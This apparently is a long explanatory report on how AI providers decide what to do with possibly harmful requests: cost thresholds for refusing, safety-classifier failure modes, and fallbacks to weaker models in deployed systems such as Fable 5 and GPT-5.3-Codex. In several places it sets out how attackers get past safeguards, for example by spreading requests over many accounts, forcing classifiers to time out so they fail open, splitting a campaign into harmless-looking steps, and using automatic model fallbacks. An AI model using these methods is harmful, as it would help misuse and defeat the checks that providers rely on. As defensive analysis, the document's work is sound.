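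Waiting is more practical for an attacker with many accounts. Suppose a provider closes an account after 20 flags within 30 days, and the classifier flags half of the attacker's requests. Each account can then make about 38 requests a month without being closed. To finish 660,000 requests in a year, the attacker needs roughly 1,430 accounts, which cost about $7,100 at $5 each. That is less than a tenth of the price of the fast search. However, the provider may change its classifiers during the year, which would undo some of the attacker's progress. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months.

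An attack is harder to spot when its requests are mixed with those of real customers. A reseller's other buyers pay for harmless requests that dilute the suspicious ones. Even without this mixing, counting flags does little against distillers, because most of their requests look harmless. If the classifier had flagged one in a thousand of the 28.8 million exchanges in the campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba, and Anthropic had closed each account after 20 flags, the operators would have lost 1,440 of about 25,000 accounts.

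Links between accounts are more useful here. If a provider finds 500 accounts that share a payment card, it can close them all at once, and the attacker has to obtain separate cards and vary the timing to protect the next 500. But a shared card or internet address may only show that the accounts belong to the same reseller. Closing them all would also cut off buyers who had nothing to do with the attack.

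No provider sees all of an attack that uses several companies' models. This matters less for a jailbreak search, because each company has its own classifiers and an attacker learns little about one company's by searching against another's. But a distiller can collect answers from several models, and an intruder's AI agents can use a different model for each stage of a break-in. Records of requests to a single model can also be held by different companies. Anthropic says that when customers use its strongest models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google.

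Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation attacks with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. These can help another company find a known attacker's accounts. They help less with an attacker nobody has identified yet, because each company still scores only the requests it receives, which may look harmless on their own.

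## What should a system do when it cannot tell whether a request is safe?

Even a provider that scores every request and keeps records of earlier ones will often be unsure whether a request is safe. A question about how a virus infects cells might come from a student or from someone planning an attack, and both might use the same words. The system has to respond anyway, usually within seconds.

### Fail-safe defaults and the reject option

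In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended fail-safe defaults, an idea they credited to E. Glaser. A system should deny access unless it has a reason to grant it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a system keeps a list of people who may open a file and an administrator forgets somebody, that person complains and the administrator corrects the list. If the system instead lists the people who may not open the file, anyone left off by mistake can open it, and nobody may notice.

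A classifier that looks for harmful requests works like a list of people to keep out. It lets through whatever it doesn't recognise, and people rarely complain when it misses a harmful request. A bank could build a chatbot that answers only questions about accounts and cards. The provider of a general-purpose model can't do this, because nobody can list every acceptable question in advance. Refusing every doubtful request would be safe, but it would make the model useless to many honest people. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

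One statistical way to weigh the two kinds of mistake is to give a classifier a "reject option", which lets it decline to choose a category. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for when to decline. In the simplest version, every mistake carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of d, so the classifier should decline whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds d. If d is 0.1, it should decline when it is less than 90 per cent sure. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of diagnosing tumours, where a mistake has severe consequences and a reliable answer takes scientific expertise.

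This version treats all mistakes as equally bad. For a provider, one dangerous answer can do far more damage than one unnecessary refusal, and some fallbacks still give an attacker something useful. The rule therefore needs to give these outcomes different weights.

### When to fall back

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, L the harm that a full answer to a harmful request would do, l the harm that remains if the system falls back, and c the loss to an honest user who gets the fallback. A full answer has an expected loss of pL. The fallback has an expected loss of pl + (1 - p)c, because it leaves some harm if the request is harmful and costs the user something if it isn't. The system should fall back when

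pL > pl + (1 - p)c

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(c + L - l) > c, and so

p > c / (c + L - l)

Suppose the fallback is a refusal, with c = 3, l = 0 and L = 1,000. The threshold is 3/1,003, or about 0.30 per cent. The system should refuse even if 99 per cent of such requests are honest, because one harmful answer does as much harm as about 333 unnecessary refusals. The threshold depends only on the ratios between these values, so the choice of unit doesn't affect it.

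Now suppose the fallback is a weaker model. An honest user loses less, so c = 1, but an attacker still gets some help, so l = 100. The threshold falls to 1/901, or about 0.11 per cent. The system should therefore use the weaker model on some requests that are not suspicious enough to refuse, even though it prevents less of the harm than a refusal does.

This depends on the gentler fallback still removing most of the harm. If the weaker model left l at 800, the threshold would rise to 1/201, or about 0.50 per cent, and the system should use the weaker model less readily than it refuses. With these costs, the two thresholds are equal when l is about 667.

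A provider can also use both fallbacks. With l at 100, refusal has a lower expected loss than the weaker model when 3(1 - p) is less than 100p + (1 - p), which happens when p is above about 2 per cent. The system should therefore give a full answer when p is below 0.11 per cent, switch to the weaker model between 0.11 and 2 per cent, and refuse above that.

The right threshold varies widely by subject. For a request that might produce a spam message, L, the average harm of a dangerous answer, might be only 10, and the threshold for a refusal would be 3/13, or 23 per cent. A provider that used the same threshold for spam and for biological weapons would refuse too many marketing requests or answer too many dangerous ones. The provider also has to guess L, since nobody has good figures for it.

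Estimating p is difficult too. A provider can't assume that 0.3 per cent of requests scored 0.003 by a classifier are harmful without checking. If the true rate is 0.3 per cent, a sample of 1,000 requests should contain about three harmful ones, but one or six would be unsurprising. Checking thresholds this low therefore takes many thousands of carefully labelled requests. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for different categories. Misuse is also rare, so low thresholds produce many false alarms.

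### Noticing an unusual request

A classifier's estimates are least reliable for out-of-distribution inputs, which are requests unlike those in its training data. A system that detects such a request can rely less on the estimate.

One warning sign is low confidence. In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple baseline for neural networks, which is to treat an input as suspect if the highest probability the network gives to any category is low. This worked better than chance on images, text and speech. But they also found that a network trained to recognise handwritten digits was on average 91 per cent confident when they showed it random noise.

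Unusual text is another sign that a request may be unsafe. A text's perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts it. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities q1 to qn, the perplexity is (q1 × q2 × ... × qn)^(-1/n). A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a string of gibberish might score in the thousands. A filter that flags text with high perplexity can catch jailbreaks that rely on strange strings of characters, but it may also flag misspelt questions, computer code and less common languages.

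A system can also run several classifiers and look for disagreement. If one gives a request a 2 per cent chance of being harmful and another gives it 70 per cent, at least one is badly wrong, and averaging the two to 36 per cent hides the disagreement. Agreement is less informative if the classifiers learned from the same examples, because they may all miss the same attack.

The most direct test measures how far a request is from known examples. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, trained a detector only on safe requests, about 40,000 from three public collections. Three language models turn each request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector compares a new request's numbers with those of the safe requests and flags it if the match is poor. It needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can detect a new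 attack.

The researchers compared the detector with other methods, including Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier. Llama Guard normally returns only "safe" or "unsafe", which leaves no threshold to adjust, so they also tried a version that uses the probabilities the model assigns to those two words. The table shows how many safe requests each method flagged when set to catch 95 per cent of the harmful texts. The ranges cover two versions of the new detector.

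| Source of the harmful texts | New detector | Llama Guard 3 1B, using probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|
| OffensEval | 2–3% | 70% |
| AdvBench | 16–17% | 75% |
| HarmBench | 58.5–67% | 36% |
| BeaverTails | 78–88% | 94% |

The excellent result on OffensEval is probably partly due to differences in writing style. OffensEval consists of Twitter posts, while the safe examples were instructions to an AI assistant, so a detector can separate many of them without identifying what makes a post offensive. HarmBench's harmful requests are written much like ordinary instructions, and the new detector did worse on these than Llama Guard's probabilities did.

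Other detectors have also done much worse on unfamiliar data. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers as the model processes a request. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on test data similar to their training data. On data from other sources, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, and some probes were wrong almost every time. The probes seemed to have learned superficial patterns in the text rather than what made a request harmful.

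*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a much smaller drop, of 4 to 8 points in F1 score, when its detector was trained on one collection and tested on another. (F1 combines the share of harmful requests a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) The detector, HERALD, tracks how signs of harmfulness build up from one layer of the model to the next. It also passed most of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

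Retraining a detector on the right examples can help a great deal. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, classify a request by whether it is closer to typical harmful examples or typical harmless ones. After they adapted the method to each of four datasets, it beat a larger version of Llama Guard by 0.173 to 0.310 in ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. But they used Llama Guard as released, without adapting it to the datasets. A provider facing a new attack also has no labelled examples of it to adapt the method with.

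*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags unfamiliar requests during use and updates its classifier with them. The researchers tested the updating with 992 jailbreak prompts of ten types, all of which the system had already correctly flagged as unfamiliar. On a live service, some unfamiliar requests would come from honest users with unusual jobs. A system that learned to treat those as attacks would get worse, so somebody has to check the examples before the classifier learns from them.

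### Harmful requests that look ordinary

All these tests detect unusual text, but a harmful request can be fluent, short and similar to thousands of honest ones. The AkiraBot spam tool requested marketing copy, and the attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic found in 2025 divided their break-ins into routine technical jobs. An attacker who knows the provider looks for strange wording can ask another model to rewrite the request in plain English.

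Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts must deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That is true of many automated jailbreaks, but not of requests that the model answers because it can't detect their purpose. Their results on HarmBench and BeaverTails suggest this exception, and they acknowledge that subtler attacks remain difficult for every method they tested. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports a similar problem in one of its tests and attributes it to the close similarity in meaning between the normal and unusual data.

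A better text detector can't help with some dual-use questions. If a nurse and a poisoner send the same sentence, any detector that reads only that sentence must give both the same score. To tell them apart, the provider needs other information, such as the account's history or a trusted access scheme. Without that information, the provider can at best choose a fallback that is acceptable whichever of them is asking.

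### Choosing a fallback

The main options differ in what they cost honest users and in what they leave to attackers.

| Fallback | Loss to an honest user (c) | Harm that may remain (l) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | The whole answer, often with little explanation | None directly |
| Refusal | The answer, though the model can explain why | None directly |
| Partial safe answer | The sensitive details | Whatever an attacker can do with general information |
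| Clarifying question | Some time | The full harm, if the attacker lies successfully |
| Weaker model | Some quality | Whatever the weaker model can provide |
| Fewer tools | Some automation | Text, including plans or code to run elsewhere |
| Human review | A wait, and some privacy | Little, unless the reviewer makes a mistake |

A fixed message takes the least computation and is the most predictable, because no model writes it. In 2024 Google's Gemini replied to questions about elections by saying that it was still learning how to answer them and suggesting Google Search. The system only had to recognise the subject, so clever wording did not help an attacker whose question was still recognisably about elections. The drawback is that someone with a simple factual question gets the same reply.

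Fixed messages can also give too much away. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a 2024 guide to the filter on its Azure OpenAI service, shows an error that includes the words "Please modify your prompt and retry". The error also lists whether the request was flagged for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm, with a severity rating for each. An honest developer can use these details to fix a false positive, but an attacker's program can also use them, because a drop from "high" to "medium" shows that a change in wording is working. The Boundary Point Jailbreaking attack succeeded with less information, using only a yes or no on whether each request was flagged.

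AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends deciding in advance what an application will do when a safeguard is triggered. Its *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* mentions withholding the answer or putting a disclaimer in front of it. A disclaimer can help when the danger is that an honest user will believe a false statement, but it does nothing against deliberate misuse, because the attacker ignores it. In the decision rule, this makes l equal to L and raises the threshold to 100 per cent, so preventing misuse never justifies a disclaimer that causes honest users even a small loss.

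A refusal written by the model can include a reason and suggest an alternative. But training a model to choose between complying and refusing makes its response depend heavily on how a request is worded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

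### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to judge the safety of its answer instead of the user's intent. When asked the engineering version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to give specific values. It pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. Someone planning a licensed display could use that help, which leaves out the details a bomb-maker would need.

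The training begins with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives only general guidance, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Two other models then score each of GPT-5's answers from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and the other for safety (s). The reward is h × s, so an answer that is useful but clearly unsafe gets 0. If both responses are fully safe (s = 1), a curt refusal with h = 0.1 gets 0.1 and a partial answer with h = 0.6 gets 0.6.

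However, the formula can favour an answer that breaks the rules slightly. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 earns 0.7, more than the safe partial answer. A provider that wants a firm limit on some subjects could give every violation there a safety score of 0, or check the finished answer with a separate classifier.

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with another model grading the answers. GPT-5's reasoning version scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. It was also more helpful. But GPT-5 was a newer and more capable model, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the new training.

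The researchers therefore also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on malicious ones, although it declined slightly on malicious requests about crime and other illicit activity. Among the safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, but the one with safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Safe completions reduced c there without an obvious increase in risk.

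The graders rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. This is some evidence that l is fairly low for partial answers, though it again compares two different models. In the controlled comparison, human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy judged 90 per cent of answers safe with safe-completion training, against 87 per cent with refusal training. They found safe completions more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and less helpful in 30 per cent.

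These tests graded each answer by itself. An attacker can ask for general guidance on each part of a problem and combine the answers, much as the espionage campaign did with its technical jobs. Answers that are acceptable individually may do more harm together, so a system that gives partial answers still needs to monitor them across requests.

### Questions, weaker models, fewer tools and human review

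A clarifying question is useful when a request is ambiguous. If someone asks how to "kill a process", the system can ask whether they mean a computer program. Asking is much less useful when the system doubts the user's honesty. Suppose that a request has a 0.5 per cent chance of being harmful, and that 95 per cent of honest users and 90 per cent of attackers would give a reassuring reply. After such a reply, the chance that the request is harmful is still about 0.47 per cent. The attackers in the espionage campaign had a cover story ready. If software sent the request overnight, there may be nobody to answer the question.

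Switching to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI does with its programming agent Codex, needs no cooperation from the user. It protects against harm only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or has stronger safeguards. Microsoft's design guidance for AI systems suggests falling back to simpler automated methods when confidence drops below a threshold. It notes that users may not notice a small difference, and advises designers to consider telling them about a larger one, especially if the stakes are high. It also warns that a fallback may come too late. If an agent has already copied a stolen database, switching to a weaker model for the next step won't undo the damage.

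Agents need another option, because much of the harm they do comes from their actions. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program should have only the access it needs for its job. When a request looks suspicious, a system could let an agent go on reading files but not run commands or send data to another computer. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* describes checks at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool calls, the data the tools return, and the final output. A check on proposed tool calls can block one dangerous action while the rest of the task continues, but it does little to stop requests for harmful text, which need no tools.

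According to AWS, human review gives the most confidence that an answer is acceptable but takes the longest. AWS recommends reserving it for the most critical answers and using highly trained reviewers. If a service receives a million requests a day and each review takes five minutes, reviewing 0.1 per cent of them requires about ten people working eight-hour shifts, and reviewing 1 per cent requires more than a hundred. A person asking a chatbot a question is unlikely to wait an hour for the answer, so human review suits decisions about accounts better than decisions about most individual requests.

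### When the safeguard itself fails

A classifier can crash, run out of memory or take too long. The system then has no score for the request, and must either fail closed, by blocking it, or fail open, by letting it through.

Microsoft's filter for models on Azure fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The reply carries the normal success code, so the developer can discover the problem only by looking for an error message inside it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of silent failure. If a system failed closed instead, users would soon complain.

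Other companies let the customer choose what happens when a safety check fails. Cloudflare offers a service that checks requests to AI models with Llama Guard, which typically adds about half a second. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, a customer can set each category of harm to "block" or "flag". When the classifier doesn't respond, Cloudflare blocks the request if any category is set to "block", and lets it through unchecked if the customer has used only "flag". The output check can also offer no protection when it is working normally. On one of Cloudflare's interfaces, an answer streamed to the user as the model writes it arrives in full even if the classifier identifies it as harmful.

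The software vendor LangWatch makes its checks on answers fail closed by default, with an option to fail open for low-stakes traffic. TrueFoundry, another vendor, suggests that customers start by only recording violations, then block violations but fail open, and finally fail closed if they need strict compliance. It calls the fail-open setting "graceful degradation", though it is the protection that degrades while the app keeps working.

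The decision rule can also be used when the classifier fails and gives no score. The best estimate of p is then the share of harmful requests among those that reach the system during such failures. If that share is 0.01 per cent, well below the 0.30 per cent threshold for a refusal in the earlier example, the system should fail open. If a dangerous answer would do a thousand times as much harm, so that L is a million, the threshold falls to 0.0003 per cent and the system should fail closed.

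But attackers can cause failures deliberately, which makes p higher than usual during those failures. If 50 of 10,000 timed-out requests come from attackers, p is 0.5 per cent, and a system with the original costs should fail closed. Very long inputs might make a classifier time out, and a flood of requests can overload it. The engineering blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that companies often give their safety classifiers only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the classifiers overload first. If the main model can handle 1,000 requests a second and the classifier only 600, a system that fails open leaves a third of requests unchecked when traffic reaches 900 a second.

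A rate limit makes it harder to overload the safety classifier with a flood of requests from one account. If the classifier is overloaded, failing closed, which means refusing any request that has not been checked, stops attackers from getting unchecked answers but also blocks honest users. Providers can reduce both problems by giving the classifier enough capacity and keeping a simpler one in reserve. They can also run independent checks in parallel. Three checks that take 200, 300 and 500 milliseconds need a full second in sequence but only half a second in parallel, which leaves more time before the system times out.

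### When a backup model undoes a refusal

Many applications have another sort of fallback, which keeps the service running by sending requests to a second model when the first is unavailable. This can have the opposite effect to a safe fallback, because the second model may answer a request that the first provider deliberately blocked.

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, makes it easy to accidentally send a blocked request to another model. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error from the first model can by default send the request to the next one on the developer's list. These errors include downtime, inputs that are too long, rate limits and moderation flags. One of OpenRouter's examples lists Anthropic's latest Claude Sonnet first and MythoMax, a 13-billion-parameter open-weight model, second. If a moderation filter blocked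 a request to Claude, OpenRouter could then send it to MythoMax.

The harm depends on the second model. A small, old one may be unable to help with a difficult attack, in which case the result resembles a deliberate switch to a weaker model. But the developer could also list a strong model with looser safeguards. The automatic switch saves an attacker the work of trying another model by hand. It also exposes an honest company's app to misuse by its own users, since a user whose harmful request fails on the first model automatically gets a second attempt. Switching after a rate limit similarly lets a program continue at full speed on another provider's model.

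Switching models automatically also helps honest users, since someone whose harmless question triggers a false positive may get an answer from the second model without seeing an error. A developer can keep much of this benefit by switching freely after an outage, but showing the refusal or using only a backup chosen for safety after a moderation flag. For rate limits, the developer can cap each user's total requests across all the models. The first provider can't impose any of this because it doesn't see where the request goes next.

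## How do deployed systems hand risky requests to a weaker model?

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, can also pass a blocked request to a second model. Anthropic controls which models may take over, so a blocked request can't go to an old open-weight model as it can on OpenRouter. This arrangement matters a lot because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted and which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations.

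### A flagged request to Claude Fable 5

When someone using Anthropic's chat app asks Fable 5 to write a program that breaks into a server, classifiers check the request, and also the answer if Fable 5 starts writing one. If a classifier flags the request, Fable 5 doesn't answer it. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead, and the app told the user about the switch. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. By August 2026, flagged biology requests were going to a newer model, Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

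Developers who use the API have to switch the fallback on. Otherwise, a flagged request returns a refusal, which their software receives as a normal, successful response. The refusal contains a short explanation and usually a label for the policy area. Anthropic currently uses five labels.

| Label | What the request could do | Harmless requests that can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware or breaking into software | Legitimate security work |
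| bio | Help with dangerous laboratory methods | Beneficial life science |
| frontier_llm | Help to develop competing AI models | Ordinary machine-learning work |
| reasoning_extraction | Make the model write out its internal reasoning | Prompts that ask for a scratchpad or running notes |
| general_harms | Break another part of the usage policy | Harmless work in those areas |

In the default fallback setting, Anthropic chooses the second model based on the label and the model the customer first asked for. Some labels have no fallback. For example, if a request tries to extract Claude's reasoning, the refusal stands, and Anthropic advises the developer to change the prompt. At launch, the company had said Opus 4.8 would answer requests flagged as distillation. Refusing attempts to extract reasoning is probably safer, since a distiller can also train on a weaker model's reasoning.

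Developers can instead name up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order. Each must be on Anthropic's list of permitted substitutes for the original model. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the institute's software for testing models, lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted substitute for Fable 5, although Anthropic names Opus 5 for biology. This may be because the list covers only the models that developers can choose themselves. If every model refuses, the user gets the last refusal.

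The API response identifies the model that answered and marks where the switch happened. Developers decide whether to tell their apps' users.

### Stops in mid-answer and the one-hour memory

A classifier sometimes flags an answer after Fable 5 has written part of it. If the developer streams answers to users as the model writes them, the fallback model continues from the partial text. It receives only that text, without Fable 5's internal reasoning or unfinished tool calls. If the developer receives each answer in one piece, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model starts over.

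Streaming leaves an attacker with more, because they keep whatever Fable 5 wrote before the stop and the weaker model builds on it. If Fable 5 had already done the hard part, such as finding an obscure flaw in a program, the weaker model might finish a job it couldn't have done alone. How often this happens depends on how early the classifiers react.

For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API stores a hash, a short code calculated from the conversation so far, along with the name of the model that answered. Later turns with the fallback switched on go straight to that model, skipping Fable 5. Anthropic does this to save customers from paying for attempts that would probably fail again. It warns developers that this routing is not guaranteed and that the API may try Fable 5 again at any time.

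The memory is a weak obstacle to attackers, because a program that opens a new conversation or changes an early message should get a different hash and reach Fable 5 again at once. It affects honest users more, because a harmless follow-up question in the same conversation also goes to the weaker model.

The setting doesn't carry over to every request an agent makes. If one of the agent's tools makes its own calls to Claude, the developer has to switch the fallback on separately for those calls. A developer who forgets gets refusals rather than unsafe answers.

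### Where the fallback meets the rate limits

Every attempt counts against the rate limits of the model that made it, even if a classifier stopped it before the model wrote a word. A flagged request that falls back therefore uses one request from Fable 5's allowance and one from the second model's. If all 20 turns of a conversation look risky, the one-hour memory can cut Fable 5's attempts from 20 to one, but the second model still handles all 20.

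Counting refused attempts toward the rate limit keeps the limit useful against a jailbreak search. If refusals were exempt, a program could test wordings against the classifier as fast as it could send them, and the limit would apply only after the program found one that worked.

When a customer reaches the rate limit for Fable 5 itself, the API returns the usual error and doesn't send the request to the second model. Only a classifier can trigger the switch, so a program can't get around the limit as it can under OpenRouter's default.

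If the second model has reached its own limit or is overloaded, the API skips it and returns Fable 5's refusal, along with the name of a model to try directly. The fallback thus fails closed under load, meaning that users don't get an answer but the flagged request doesn't go back to Fable 5.

Suppose a company may send 4,000 requests a minute to the second model, and its other software already uses 3,950. If classifiers flag 200 of its Fable 5 requests that minute, the second model answers 50 and the other 150 are refused. Anthropic advises customers to leave enough spare capacity for the flagged requests they expect. Its limits apply to the whole organisation, so one abusive user of an app could use up that capacity and cause other users' flagged requests to be refused. The developer could prevent this by capping each user's requests.

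### What makes a weaker model safe enough

Anthropic says it sends biology requests to Opus 5 because that model has less biological capability than Fable 5 and so can't give a malicious user as much help. The design also depends on the weaker model being at least as well guarded as the model it replaces.

Both conditions affect l, the harm that remains after a fallback. This harm is roughly the harm an answer from the weaker model would do, multiplied by the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Suppose an answer from the strong model would do 1,000 units of harm, but the model is trained to refuse most harmful requests and answers only 5 per cent of them. The expected harm is 50 units per harmful request. If an answer from the weaker model would do only 200 units of harm, but the model answers 60 per cent of harmful requests, the expected harm is 120 units, so switching to it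 would make things worse.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 is well ahead of the Opus models in biology. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80 per cent of the time. But these comparisons measured the quality of research ideas, and an attacker following a known method may not need new ideas.

The second condition looks doubtful for Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's 400-turn test, the automated attacker succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5. Older models could usually do the tasks, so using a less capable model offered little protection. An attacker with a similarly simple task may do better after the switch to the weaker model.

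A refusal wouldn't have stopped that attacker either, because anyone with an account could use Opus 4.8 directly. The fallback only saves someone whom Fable 5 would have refused the step of switching models. Handing requests to the weaker model therefore adds little harm as long as that model is on general sale, however poorly guarded it is. This is the best argument for the design, but it would fail if the provider withdrew a model from sale because of its weaknesses and kept using it as a fallback.

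The argument also holds only if the two models together are no more dangerous than the weaker one alone. An attacker could have Fable 5 do the harmless-looking parts of a job and leave the flagged parts to Opus 4.8, all in one conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a similar risk, that attackers might split a complex campaign into many low-risk steps, and calls it under-studied.

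Attackers can reach Fable 5's fallback just by asking an openly harmful question. In other systems, people have manipulated routers, the programs that choose a model for each request, into sending requests to poorly guarded models.

### Tests of Fable 5's safeguards

At launch Anthropic published a cybersecurity evaluation in which the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the tasks. Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of handing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The result shows that the classifiers recognise undisguised attacks, but it doesn't measure what an attacker would get from Opus 4.8, which answers flagged requests in the chat app.

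Measuring that would take two more runs of the same tasks, one with the fallback switched on and one with Opus 4.8 alone. If the scores matched, the fallback would have given attackers nothing beyond what they could already get from Opus 4.8. A higher score with the fallback would mean that the two models together achieved more than Opus 4.8 did alone.

Other tests did include attempts at evasion. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. This was a fairly easy test for a new system because it used single requests and known methods.

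The bug bounty and the UK AI Security Institute's tests were harder. More than 1,000 hours of the bounty produced no universal jailbreak, and the institute made only partial progress towards one. These results suggest that getting past the classifiers takes skill and time, which is roughly what Anthropic had aimed for. They concern access to Fable 5, so they don't show how much the fallback model helps an attacker who fails to get past the classifiers.

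The fallback also complicates independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. UK AISI warns that its testing software typically scores a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. A tester who overlooks this could mistake a well-guarded model for an incapable one. The software can now record each switch to a fallback model, and stop a test when the model refuses.

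### The July 2026 return

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before a reported jailbreak led to its withdrawal. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

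Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. The company says the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If they were, a 99 per cent block rate would offer limited protection against a program that could try hundreds of times. The figure covers only this technique.

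Blocked requests again go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests, as could OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Someone who repeats the Amazon technique may get much the same help from the fallback, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. This supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak exposed no ability unique to Fable 5, but it also means the new classifier prevented little harm in this case.

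Anthropic explains the incident with what it calls a safety margin. It deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. A jailbreak can therefore get a request within this margin past the classifiers without producing anything dangerous, and Anthropic says all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this kind. A fallback makes a wide margin less disruptive, because users whose requests fall within it still get an answer.

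To help companies and governments judge such reports, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to use
- how easily others can find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same things.

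The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

A harmful request that the classifiers miss still goes to the strongest model, however good the fallback model is. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content. It also trains Fable 5 itself to decline dangerous requests and reviews past use for patterns of misuse.

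### OpenAI's switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2

OpenAI began handing risky requests to a weaker model four months before Anthropic released Fable 5. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI defines this as enough capability to remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. It had no proof that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out through testing.

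OpenAI first used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then sorted these into low-risk dual-use work, high-risk dual-use work such as large-scale scanning for weaknesses, and clearly harmful actions such as stealing data. OpenAI sent some of the high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, Codex users would see a notice when this happened, at first only in a test version of the command-line program. The API logs also recorded which model had answered.

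OpenAI also tracked each account's risk over time. Repeated flags could lead it to reroute all of an account's requests, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). A programmer who had spent a week testing a client's defences might then get GPT-5.2 even when asking for help with a web page. Affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI said it planned to replace account-level checks with checks on individual requests in most cases.

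Rerouting a whole account is harder for an attacker to escape than Anthropic's one-hour memory, because the attacker needs another account and opening a new conversation doesn't help. But a few false positives can make an honest customer lose access to the better model for all requests.

The reasoning model was imprecise, so false positives were likely. OpenAI tested it on hard cases, including borderline requests and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the figures would be different for ordinary traffic. It caught 77.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts, but only 37.1 per cent of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. For the main model's answers, it caught 88.8 per cent of the dangerous ones, and 24.1 per cent of those it flagged were dangerous.

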